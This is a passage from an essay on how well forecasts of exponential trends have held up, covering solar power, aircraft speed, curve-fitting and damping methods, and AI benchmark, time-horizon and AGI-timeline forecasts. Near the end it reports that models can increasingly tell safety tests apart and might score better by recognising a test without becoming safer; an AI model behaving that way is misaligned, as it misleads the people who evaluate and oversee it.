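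Solar was also too small to affect the IEA's totals. When a journalist asked about the low projections in 2015, Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, replied that 95% of its renewable projections, those for hydropower and wind, had been "on the dot". He put solar's share of the world's energy at 0.1%, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. A journal study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarizes, lends this defense some support. It found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar, the fastest-growing source, were far too low. By the end of 2025, the world had enough panels to supply about 12% of its electricity, according to Solarserver.

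The agency's standing reply is that its scenarios are not forecasts. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes one edition as saying that they are meant to inform decision-makers, not to predict what those people will do. This is a fair defence of any single edition, because a projection that assumes no new policies isn't wrong just because governments then adopt some. But when the same scenario comes out low year after year, readers who use it to plan power grids and factories need to know that.

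The IEA's actual forecasts, which it publishes separately, have also been inaccurate, which weakens the reply. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reports that in May 2021 the agency raised its forecast for the growth of wind and solar by 25% after only six months. The agency also expected nearly 40% more growth in 2021 than it had a year earlier, though that earlier forecast dated from the first months of the pandemic. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) gives the latest forecast as 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031. That averages 600 GW a year over six years, so the forecast is now about as flat as the scenario.

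### Forecasting cost from past trends

Simple trend models did better at forecasting the cost of solar panels. The two main ones are Wright's law and a generalized form of Moore's law. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates a product's cost to the total amount ever produced: cost = a × (total production)^(−b). Each doubling of total production therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is about 20% for solar panels (b ≈ 0.32). Under the generalized Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

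When production grows exponentially, the two rules give nearly the same forecast. If total production of panels grows by 30% a year, it doubles about every 2.6 years, and under Wright's law the cost falls by 8% every year.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such rules on the costs of 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data available up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what came later. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond extended the method by estimating how large the errors tend to be for forecasts of different lengths, so that each forecast comes with a range. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of this research.

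In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from larger energy models of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, solar power in 2020 would have cost 77% of what it did in 2010, and at 6% a year it would have cost 54%. The actual figure was about 20%.

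These results are good evidence that experts can be too cautious about a steady trend, but they don't imply that every technology improves. Way and colleagues point out that inflation-adjusted prices of coal, oil and gas have shown no lasting fall in more than a century, and a forecaster who followed past trends would have predicted that too. The datasets also overrepresent technologies that lasted long enough for somebody to record their costs. A cost forecast alone doesn't determine how much people will install, which also depends on grids, permits and demand.

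The solar forecasts may also be famous partly because they missed by so much. Forecasts for nuclear power, by contrast, were too high. In the mid-1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350.

### Aircraft speed

The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official air speed record in 1906, at 41 km/h. The table lists speed records for aircraft that take off under their own power.

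| Year | Aircraft | Record speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin racing monoplane | 204 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | 709 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor jet fighter | 975 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 research jet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A interceptor | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 spy plane | 3,530 |

From 1913 to 1965, the aircraft speed record doubled about every 13 years. At that pace it would have passed 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, in about 2005. But the record the SR-71 set in 1976 still stands.

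Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 300 km/h, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at about 900 km/h, an increase of 5% a year. If that growth had continued, airliners would now fly at about 27,000 km/h and cross from London to New York in 12 minutes. A straight line through the same two speeds gives about 2,750 km/h today, still about three times too high. The best forecast in 1958 would have been no change, the same kind of forecast that failed badly for solar.

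Few people in the 1960s expected 12-minute crossings, but many expected supersonic airliners. The US aviation authorities foresaw a market for 500 of them by 1990. Boeing designed the 747 so that airlines could use it for freight, because it thought faster planes would soon take over passenger travel. The US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,100 km/h from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it, and they flew 14 in total.

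### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The main obstacle was drag, which rises steeply as a plane approaches the speed of sound and shock waves form around it. This is why most airliners stay at about 85% of the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising height. A 747 in cruise gets about 17 tons of lift for each ton of drag, while Concorde at full speed got about 7. Concorde's engines therefore had to produce more than twice as much thrust for each ton of the plane's weight.

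Concorde burned more than three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, and oil prices rose sharply in 1973, before it had carried any paying passengers. It was also very loud, and at supersonic speed it produced a sonic boom that was heard on the ground all along its path. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which left Concorde with mainly ocean routes.

Each further increase in speed also saved passengers less time. At 300 km/h, the 5,570 km from London to New York would take almost 19 hours. At 900 km/h, the flight takes about 6 hours, which saves over 12 hours. Increasing the speed to 2,100 km/h saves another three and a half hours, but getting to and from the airport takes as long as before.

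The history of aircraft speed partly supports Kurzweil's view that a new method takes over when an old one runs out. Piston-engined planes reached 755 km/h in 1939 and only about 850 km/h fifty years later, because the tips of a propeller reach the speed of sound before the plane does. Jets had taken over long before then, and rockets followed. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 traveled at almost 40,000 km/h. The record for the fastest human travel was still rising rapidly a decade after airliner speed had leveled off, but the methods that kept raising it cost far too much for ordinary travel. A technology's best performance may keep improving after the version most people use has stopped improving.

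### Telling the two apart early

Trends with very different ceilings look alike at first, often for years. For example, two logistic curves that start at 1 and nearly double each year at first will stay close together for several years, even if one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 100,000.

| Year | Growth with no ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
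| 6.6 | 100 | 91 | 99.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |

Someone whose measurements are off by 10% would need more than six years to tell the curves apart reliably. By year 10, one quantity is halfway to its ceiling and the other has covered 1% of the distance to its own.

Fitting an S-curve to the data is an obvious way to estimate a trend's ceiling, but in simulations, fits made early in the trend usually put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated thousands of logistic curves with a known ceiling and some random noise, and applied a standard fitting method to 50 yearly observations from each. When the latest observation had reached 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was only 0.4 times the true value. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times the true value, a fairly narrow range that could make the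 fits look reliable.

Another common method had a better median estimate, 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The downward bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the full curve. Wagenvoort explains that early data give a good estimate of the growth rate but a poor one of the ceiling, because many combinations of ceiling and turning point fit those data almost equally well.

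The same problem occurs with real data on solar power. Cremieux fitted an S-curve across countries to estimate the largest share of electricity that solar could supply. The estimate was 6% with data up to 2015, 9% with data up to 2020 and 22% with current data, and each time the leading country was already above that limit. Adding a fitted ceiling would have made ten-year forecasts four to seven times worse.

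Wagenvoort also tried to correct the bias by simulating new curves with the growth rate and noise found in the real data, measuring how far the estimated ceilings fell short, and raising the original estimate to match. In simulations, this brought the median at 5% of the curve close to the true value. Applied to real solar data up to 2024, the method projected 9,035 GW of total capacity by 2030. Wagenvoort warns that the noise in those data weakens the correction and offers the figure as an illustration. The projection already looks too high, which suggests that correcting for past pessimism can overshoot. The world had 2,960 GW at the end of 2025, so it would have to add more than 1,200 GW a year on average to reach the projection, and installations are expected to fall in 2026.

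Wagenvoort and co-authors then took a different approach, using 120 completed growth histories, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, to learn what S-curves usually look like. Their median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year. The 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000, so even with decades of data and 120 precedents, the top is 36 times the bottom. For comparison, the world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026).

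The causes of growth can help forecasters judge whether a trend will continue. When factories make more solar panels, panels get cheaper and people buy more of them, so each increase in production makes the next one easier. With airliners, each increase in speed beyond 900 km/h cost more than the last and saved less time. A forecaster in 1960 could have learned this from engineers, who already knew about drag near the speed of sound. But the problem seems clearer now than it did then, since governments with access to the same engineers still paid for supersonic airliners.

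Construction plans are another source of evidence, but only for the next year or two. In the United States, where developers of all but the smallest power plants must report their plans, Cremieux found that forecasts based on those plans were much more accurate than projections from the previous year. The same approach failed in Britain, where permits implied 17 GW of new solar capacity in 2025 but developers built less than 1 GW.

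### The case for damping a trend

Forecasters who don't know where the ceiling is can still allow for one by assuming that a trend will gradually weaken. Gardner and McKenzie gave the standard formula for trend damping in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). If a quantity now stands at L and is rising by T per period, the forecast for h periods ahead is

L + (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h) × T

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. When φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line, and when φ is 0, it is flat. When φ is 0.9, the next rise is 90% of the last one, the rise after that is 81%, and so on. The total future rise can then never exceed 9 × T.

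Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition, mostly from business and economics. It was more accurate than methods that assumed a straight line, particularly for forecasts further into the future. Damping also did well in a 2000 competition with 3,003 series, often matching or beating much more complicated methods. In 2018, the organizers of a competition with 100,000 series used an average of three simple methods, one of them damped, as the benchmark, and the winner was only about 10% more accurate.

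People also damp trends when they forecast by eye. In *Trend Damping* (2013), the psychologists Harvey and Reimers argue that people do this because trends in everyday life usually weaken. In their experiments, people flattened steep trends but made shallow ones steeper. Anchoring on the last data point could explain the flattening, but it can't produce a forecast that rises faster than the data. The pattern remained when each person saw only one series, which suggests that their expectations came from before the experiment and not from averaging over the series they saw in it.

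If Harvey and Reimers are right, this habit also explains some of the low answers in laboratory studies of exponential growth. But it may not suit a particular technology, because people learned it from prices, temperatures and children's heights, which rarely double every year or two.

The competitions are similarly limited. They tested forecasts only up to six years ahead for yearly series and 18 months ahead for monthly series, whereas forecasts of a new technology often look decades ahead.

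The next table shows forecasts of solar power and airliner speed under several rules. The solar forecasts are based on the rise from 50 GW in 2015 to 75 GW in 2016, and the airliner forecasts on the average yearly rise between 1936 and 1958. The rule in the fourth row damps the percentage growth instead of the yearly rise, a variant that the forecasting researcher James Taylor proposed in 2003. Both damped rules use a φ of 0.9 per year.

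| Forecasting rule | Solar added in 2025 (GW) | Airliner speed in 2026 (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 75 | 900 |
| Damped yearly rise | 213 | 1,150 |
| Straight line | 300 | 2,750 |
| Damped percentage growth | 701 | 1,400 |
| Constant percentage growth | 2,900 | 27,000 |
| Actual figure | 634 | about 900 |

Assuming constant percentage growth gave the worst forecasts in both columns. Solar is the standard example of experts underestimating exponential growth, but extending its 50% growth rate from 2016 would have overestimated 2025 additions by a factor of more than four. Solar additions grew by an average of 27% a year from 2016 to 2025, and by only 15% in 2025, according to Solarserver's figures. Growth slowed, but far less than the IEA assumed.

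Damping the percentage growth produces a solar forecast close to the actual figure, but partly by luck, because the result depends heavily on the damping parameter φ and nobody could have known in 2016 which value to use. The forecast for 2025 is about 440 GW with a φ of 0.85 and about 1,300 GW with a φ of 0.95.

Damping is most useful when part of a recent rise was luck or when each further gain is harder to achieve than the last. It fails when growth drives more growth, and the error increases with time. If a quantity has gone 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years, a forecast that damps the yearly rise with a φ of 0.9 can never exceed 44. If the doubling continues, the quantity passes 44 within three years.

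A forecaster can be open about this by giving a range and checking how often past ranges were right. Cremieux did so by rerunning a forecasting method with only the data available in earlier years. The outcome fell inside the predicted range 95% of the time up to 2023, but only 82% of the time after installations surged. For 2030, the method's central estimate is between 780 and 940 GW of new solar capacity, depending on the assumed ceiling. Judging by the method's past errors, there is a one-in-five chance that the world will add 600 GW or less, in which case the IEA's flat line would be the better forecast.

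## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

AI forecasts have a shorter record than solar forecasts, and they have erred in both directions. Some forecasters underestimated AI's scores on several well-known tests, and others expected self-driving cars and AGI years or decades too early. Most forecasts whose target dates have passed concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. Benchmarks make forecasts easy to check, but nobody knows which score would amount to AGI.

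### Contests with known results

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The two best known are MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 30, 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and 68%, both far outside the range they had thought likely. AI also improved faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but more slowly on one that uses images altered to fool it.

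The 50.3% result on the MATH benchmark came out on the day the 2022 forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the result had come out a day later, the forecasts for 2022 would have been too high instead of too low. The 2023 forecast of 21% would still have been far too low, since the best score that year was 69.6%.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that these were about right, as were the crowd forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

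In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a larger tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
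| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so the forecasting errors are largely the same mistake. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

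Over all 38 questions that have come due, individual participants did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Still, this result is some evidence against the view that forecasters go wrong because they rely on past trends.

In a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, those who followed AI closely made more accurate forecasts. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

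| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
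| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A new OpenAI model raised the first two scores to 24% and 71.7% while the survey was still open, so those forecasts were easier than they look. The participants underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In August and September 2025, it asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer for 2030 was about 20% in both groups (*Wave 2*, 2025). On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow.

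Under the question's rules, however, a problem counts as solved only when the institute that awards the prize says so, at least two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 for this reason, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He will probably score well on that question even though the solution came out in 2026. He gave 40% for 2030, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away.

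### Forecasts that were too fast

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Earlier, the historian Henry Adams saw coal output doubling at a steady rate and extended the pattern to human thought. Fisher and Severini recount that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Self-driving cars have also taken much longer than many people expected. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2010 the journalist Timothy B. Lee made a bet with a friend who expected these cars sooner than he did. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026, according to his article *Why it’s getting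 harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because a company with a working driverless car still has to get it approved city by city. Something similar happened after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Amodei says this came true at Anthropic but not everywhere. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, calls the prediction clearly wrong.

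### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the usual evidence that AI progress is exponential. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success, which is a quarter of h when b is 1. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work reliably for 12 hours, or that it takes 12 hours to finish the task.

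Lee gives these horizons for 50% success:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the second rate amounts to about tenfold growth each year.

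The last figure in the table is very uncertain because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it fails. METR's range for that figure is 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since o1 could be from two to five months.

The newest results have also come faster than forecasters expected. In April and May 2026, the expert panel forecast how long a task, measured by the time it takes a human, the best AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

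Critics object that the tasks are too tidy. Each is self-contained and easy to check, whereas people at work often have to find out what needs doing and may disagree about whether it was done well. METR has found evidence of this problem itself, reporting in its *Notes* that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified.

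In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. On real work inside OpenAI, the length of task AI could complete with 80% success was much shorter than the extrapolations and grew far more slowly between June and October 2026. If that continues, METR's chart is a poor guide to progress at work, though a good one for well-defined tasks.

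METR has also compared what a person and an AI would have to spend to get the same improvement, in this case faster training of a small language model. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The AI was cheaper only for budgets up to $3,300 at best, and some models were never cheaper, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

Forecasters also disagree about which curve to draw through the time horizons. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the faster growth may be a one-time gain, because companies quickly scaled up training in which models practice on problems with checkable answers. That would bring the old trend forward by less than a year, with no further gain afterward. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argues instead that growth should become faster than exponential, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes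 over several weeks may need little more to work for several months.

Other measures do not settle this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

### How well models predict text

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of its models, a measure that does not depend on tasks. Loss is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Nobody could have predicted from these percentages that the last increase would bring new mathematics.

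METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

The ratio is high partly because earlier progress was slow. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models became much more capable over that time, mostly through later stages of training that this measure leaves out. The loss therefore doesn't reflect most of the progress up to 2025, and its sharp fall since then may overstate how much the overall pace has changed. Zvi also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though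 Zvi doubts it.

### Straight lines, anchors and missing news

People may give the same low forecast because they assume linear growth, are anchored on an old figure or have missed the latest news. Forecasts for several dates help distinguish these causes because they show the shape of the growth curve each person expects.

Steinhardt's forecasters expected MATH scores to rise faster each year, but they did not foresee a sudden jump. They forecast 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, which is growth of roughly 50–65% a year. Repeating the first year's forecast rise every year would have put the score at only about 30% in 2025.

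The expert panel's forecasts look more like linear thinking. A rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of the year means doubling every seven months. The horizon would reach eight hours in 2027 at that rate, or in 2028 if it rose by the same number of hours each month. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, and the experts' was 2030, later than even linear growth would give. The experts may have expected the trend to weaken, or doubted that METR could measure such long horizons. The median forecast of the date also need not match the date implied by the median forecasts of the horizon.

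Outdated information and underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error in the 2025 revenue forecasts. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' actual figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.4 times as much. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, another error of a factor of 1.4. With both errors combined, actual revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast.

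A lack of recent news also partly explains the forecasts in the 2022 tournament. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, and the best score jumped to 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt attributes their low forecast to their failure to foresee that result. The AI experts gave higher forecasts, perhaps because some had already heard about the result.

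Anchoring is harder to identify. Hypermind showed forecasters the current scores, and one participant suspected that this pulled uninformed people toward low numbers. But the current score is also the most useful fact a forecaster can have. None of these contests separated anchoring from other causes of low forecasts. A researcher could do so by showing the current score to a random half of the forecasters, briefing a random half on the newest results, and asking everyone about several future dates.

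### How forecasters have revised their AGI dates

The *Timelines Forecast* (2025) for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted when a company would have an AI that could do all the programming its best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extended METR's trend. The model's median date was December 2028, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, preferred 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws. In May 2025, after criticism, he changed the model in ways that made his forecast somewhat later.

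By mid-2026 the group's dates had become slightly earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. The group also relies less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace programmers. Its preferred method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. If uplift minus one doubles every D months, then the time needed to go from an uplift of U to a target of V is

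D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, puts U at 2, V at 20 and D at five months, which gives 21 months and a date in spring 2028. If U is only 1.2, the date moves to spring 2029. If U stays at 2 but D is ten months, the date moves to early 2030. Large changes to these guesses shift the date by only a year or two. The assumption that uplift keeps growing exponentially matters much more, because if uplift levels off at 5, programmers never become unnecessary.

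Forecasts at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, have moved in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. The later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an update in the other direction, after several consecutive models exceeded expectations.

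The expert panel still gives much later dates. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expects it in 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

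The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews the heads of AI companies, publicly changed his forecast of AI progress in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and possibly only months, as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. A major reason for his change of mind was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

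Patel seems to have abandoned his first guess soon after new evidence appeared. OpenAI's solution to the fluid-flow problem came out only in September, and by mid-October he was already talking of a couple of years, in an interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). This doesn't show whether he moved by the right amount. Patel also described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months but would not say why. Outsiders without such employees' knowledge may give later dates without reasoning badly.

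### The case for a slowdown

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues against the idea that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, giving five reasons to doubt that it will improve itself at an ever faster rate. In one version of this idea, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may come close to human intelligence, so his argument does not rule out AGI.

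He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and rapid growth usually ends. For example, a 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off.

Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteen-fold.

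Even if most steps in research become faster, the remaining steps can limit the overall speed. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Physical limits also constrain progress, since AI needs energy, minerals and factories, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence behaves the same way, it would not grow exponentially even if computing power doubled every year.

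Recent growth has also depended on resources that companies can use only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Chipmakers could switch existing factories to AI chips, and huge amounts of digital text were already available for training. Another thousandfold increase would require new factories and power plants.

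Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a long wait for a different reason. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree mainly about how informative benchmarks are, so Erdil can expect scores to rise rapidly and automation to come late. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, but he also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Even a prepper who accepted this skeptical estimate would have reason to think about AGI now.

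Thorstad's own figures for chips can be used to answer his point about ideas. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, growing about three-million-fold, while the effort needed for each doubling rose only eighteen-fold. In a common economic model, the effort needed is proportional to capability raised to the power β, and these figures give a β of about 0.2. If AI did the research, and research effort grew in proportion to capability, progress would accelerate whenever β was below 1. But Thorstad can reject the assumption that research effort would grow in proportion to capability, because a computer with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research.

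The gains look linear partly because of the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, so if the player's rating rises linearly while the opponent's stays fixed, this ratio grows exponentially. Thorstad also challenged supporters to supply measures that grow exponentially, and METR has since published one.

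METR studied AI research at Anthropic in late 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

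The result surprised forecasters. One prominent researcher had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters put the probability of a threefold acceleration at only about 20%, even assuming AI outdid human researchers on month-long projects.

The Anthropic study is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up its own development, but it covers only about a year. Thorstad accepts that growth can accelerate for a while but doubts that it can keep accelerating over many rounds of self-improvement. Concern about AGI may not depend on that many rounds. If bottlenecks limited AI research to ten times its present speed, researchers would still make a decade's progress in a year.

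### Higher scores and greater danger

Patel once asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the mathematics olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson replied that winning gold would be one more benchmark. AI reached gold-medal level in 2025, and Patel concedes in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson was right.

A score is a better guide to a model's ability than to its danger. A rise in the time horizon from one hour to two and a rise from 100 hours to 200 are both one doubling, but METR's method doesn't show that they add the same danger. A model might be almost harmless until it can complete one particular task, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and then become very dangerous. Danger also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has.

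The 2025 survey came closest to testing forecasts of danger, because participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median participant gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many participants had doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training. The median forecast was 60% for an increase in the cybersecurity rating and 65% for the autonomy rating, and both rose. These ratings measure what a model could help someone do, so they don't directly measure the chance of a disaster.

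Scores on safety tests can mislead in the other direction. A study in METR's *Notes* compared 19 tests of whether models behave well with 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test looks fake or like a trap. A model could therefore score better on safety by recognizing the test, without becoming any safer.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions resolved so far was almost unrelated to how likely they thought human extinction or another catastrophe was by 2100. A good record on such questions therefore does not show whose estimate of the danger to trust.

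## Failed predictions of catastrophe as evidence about AI

Predictions of disaster have a much longer record than forecasting tournaments. For about a century, people have predicted that some technology would soon destroy civilization. Because none of these predictions has come true, many skeptics conclude that similar predictions about AI are probably wrong too.

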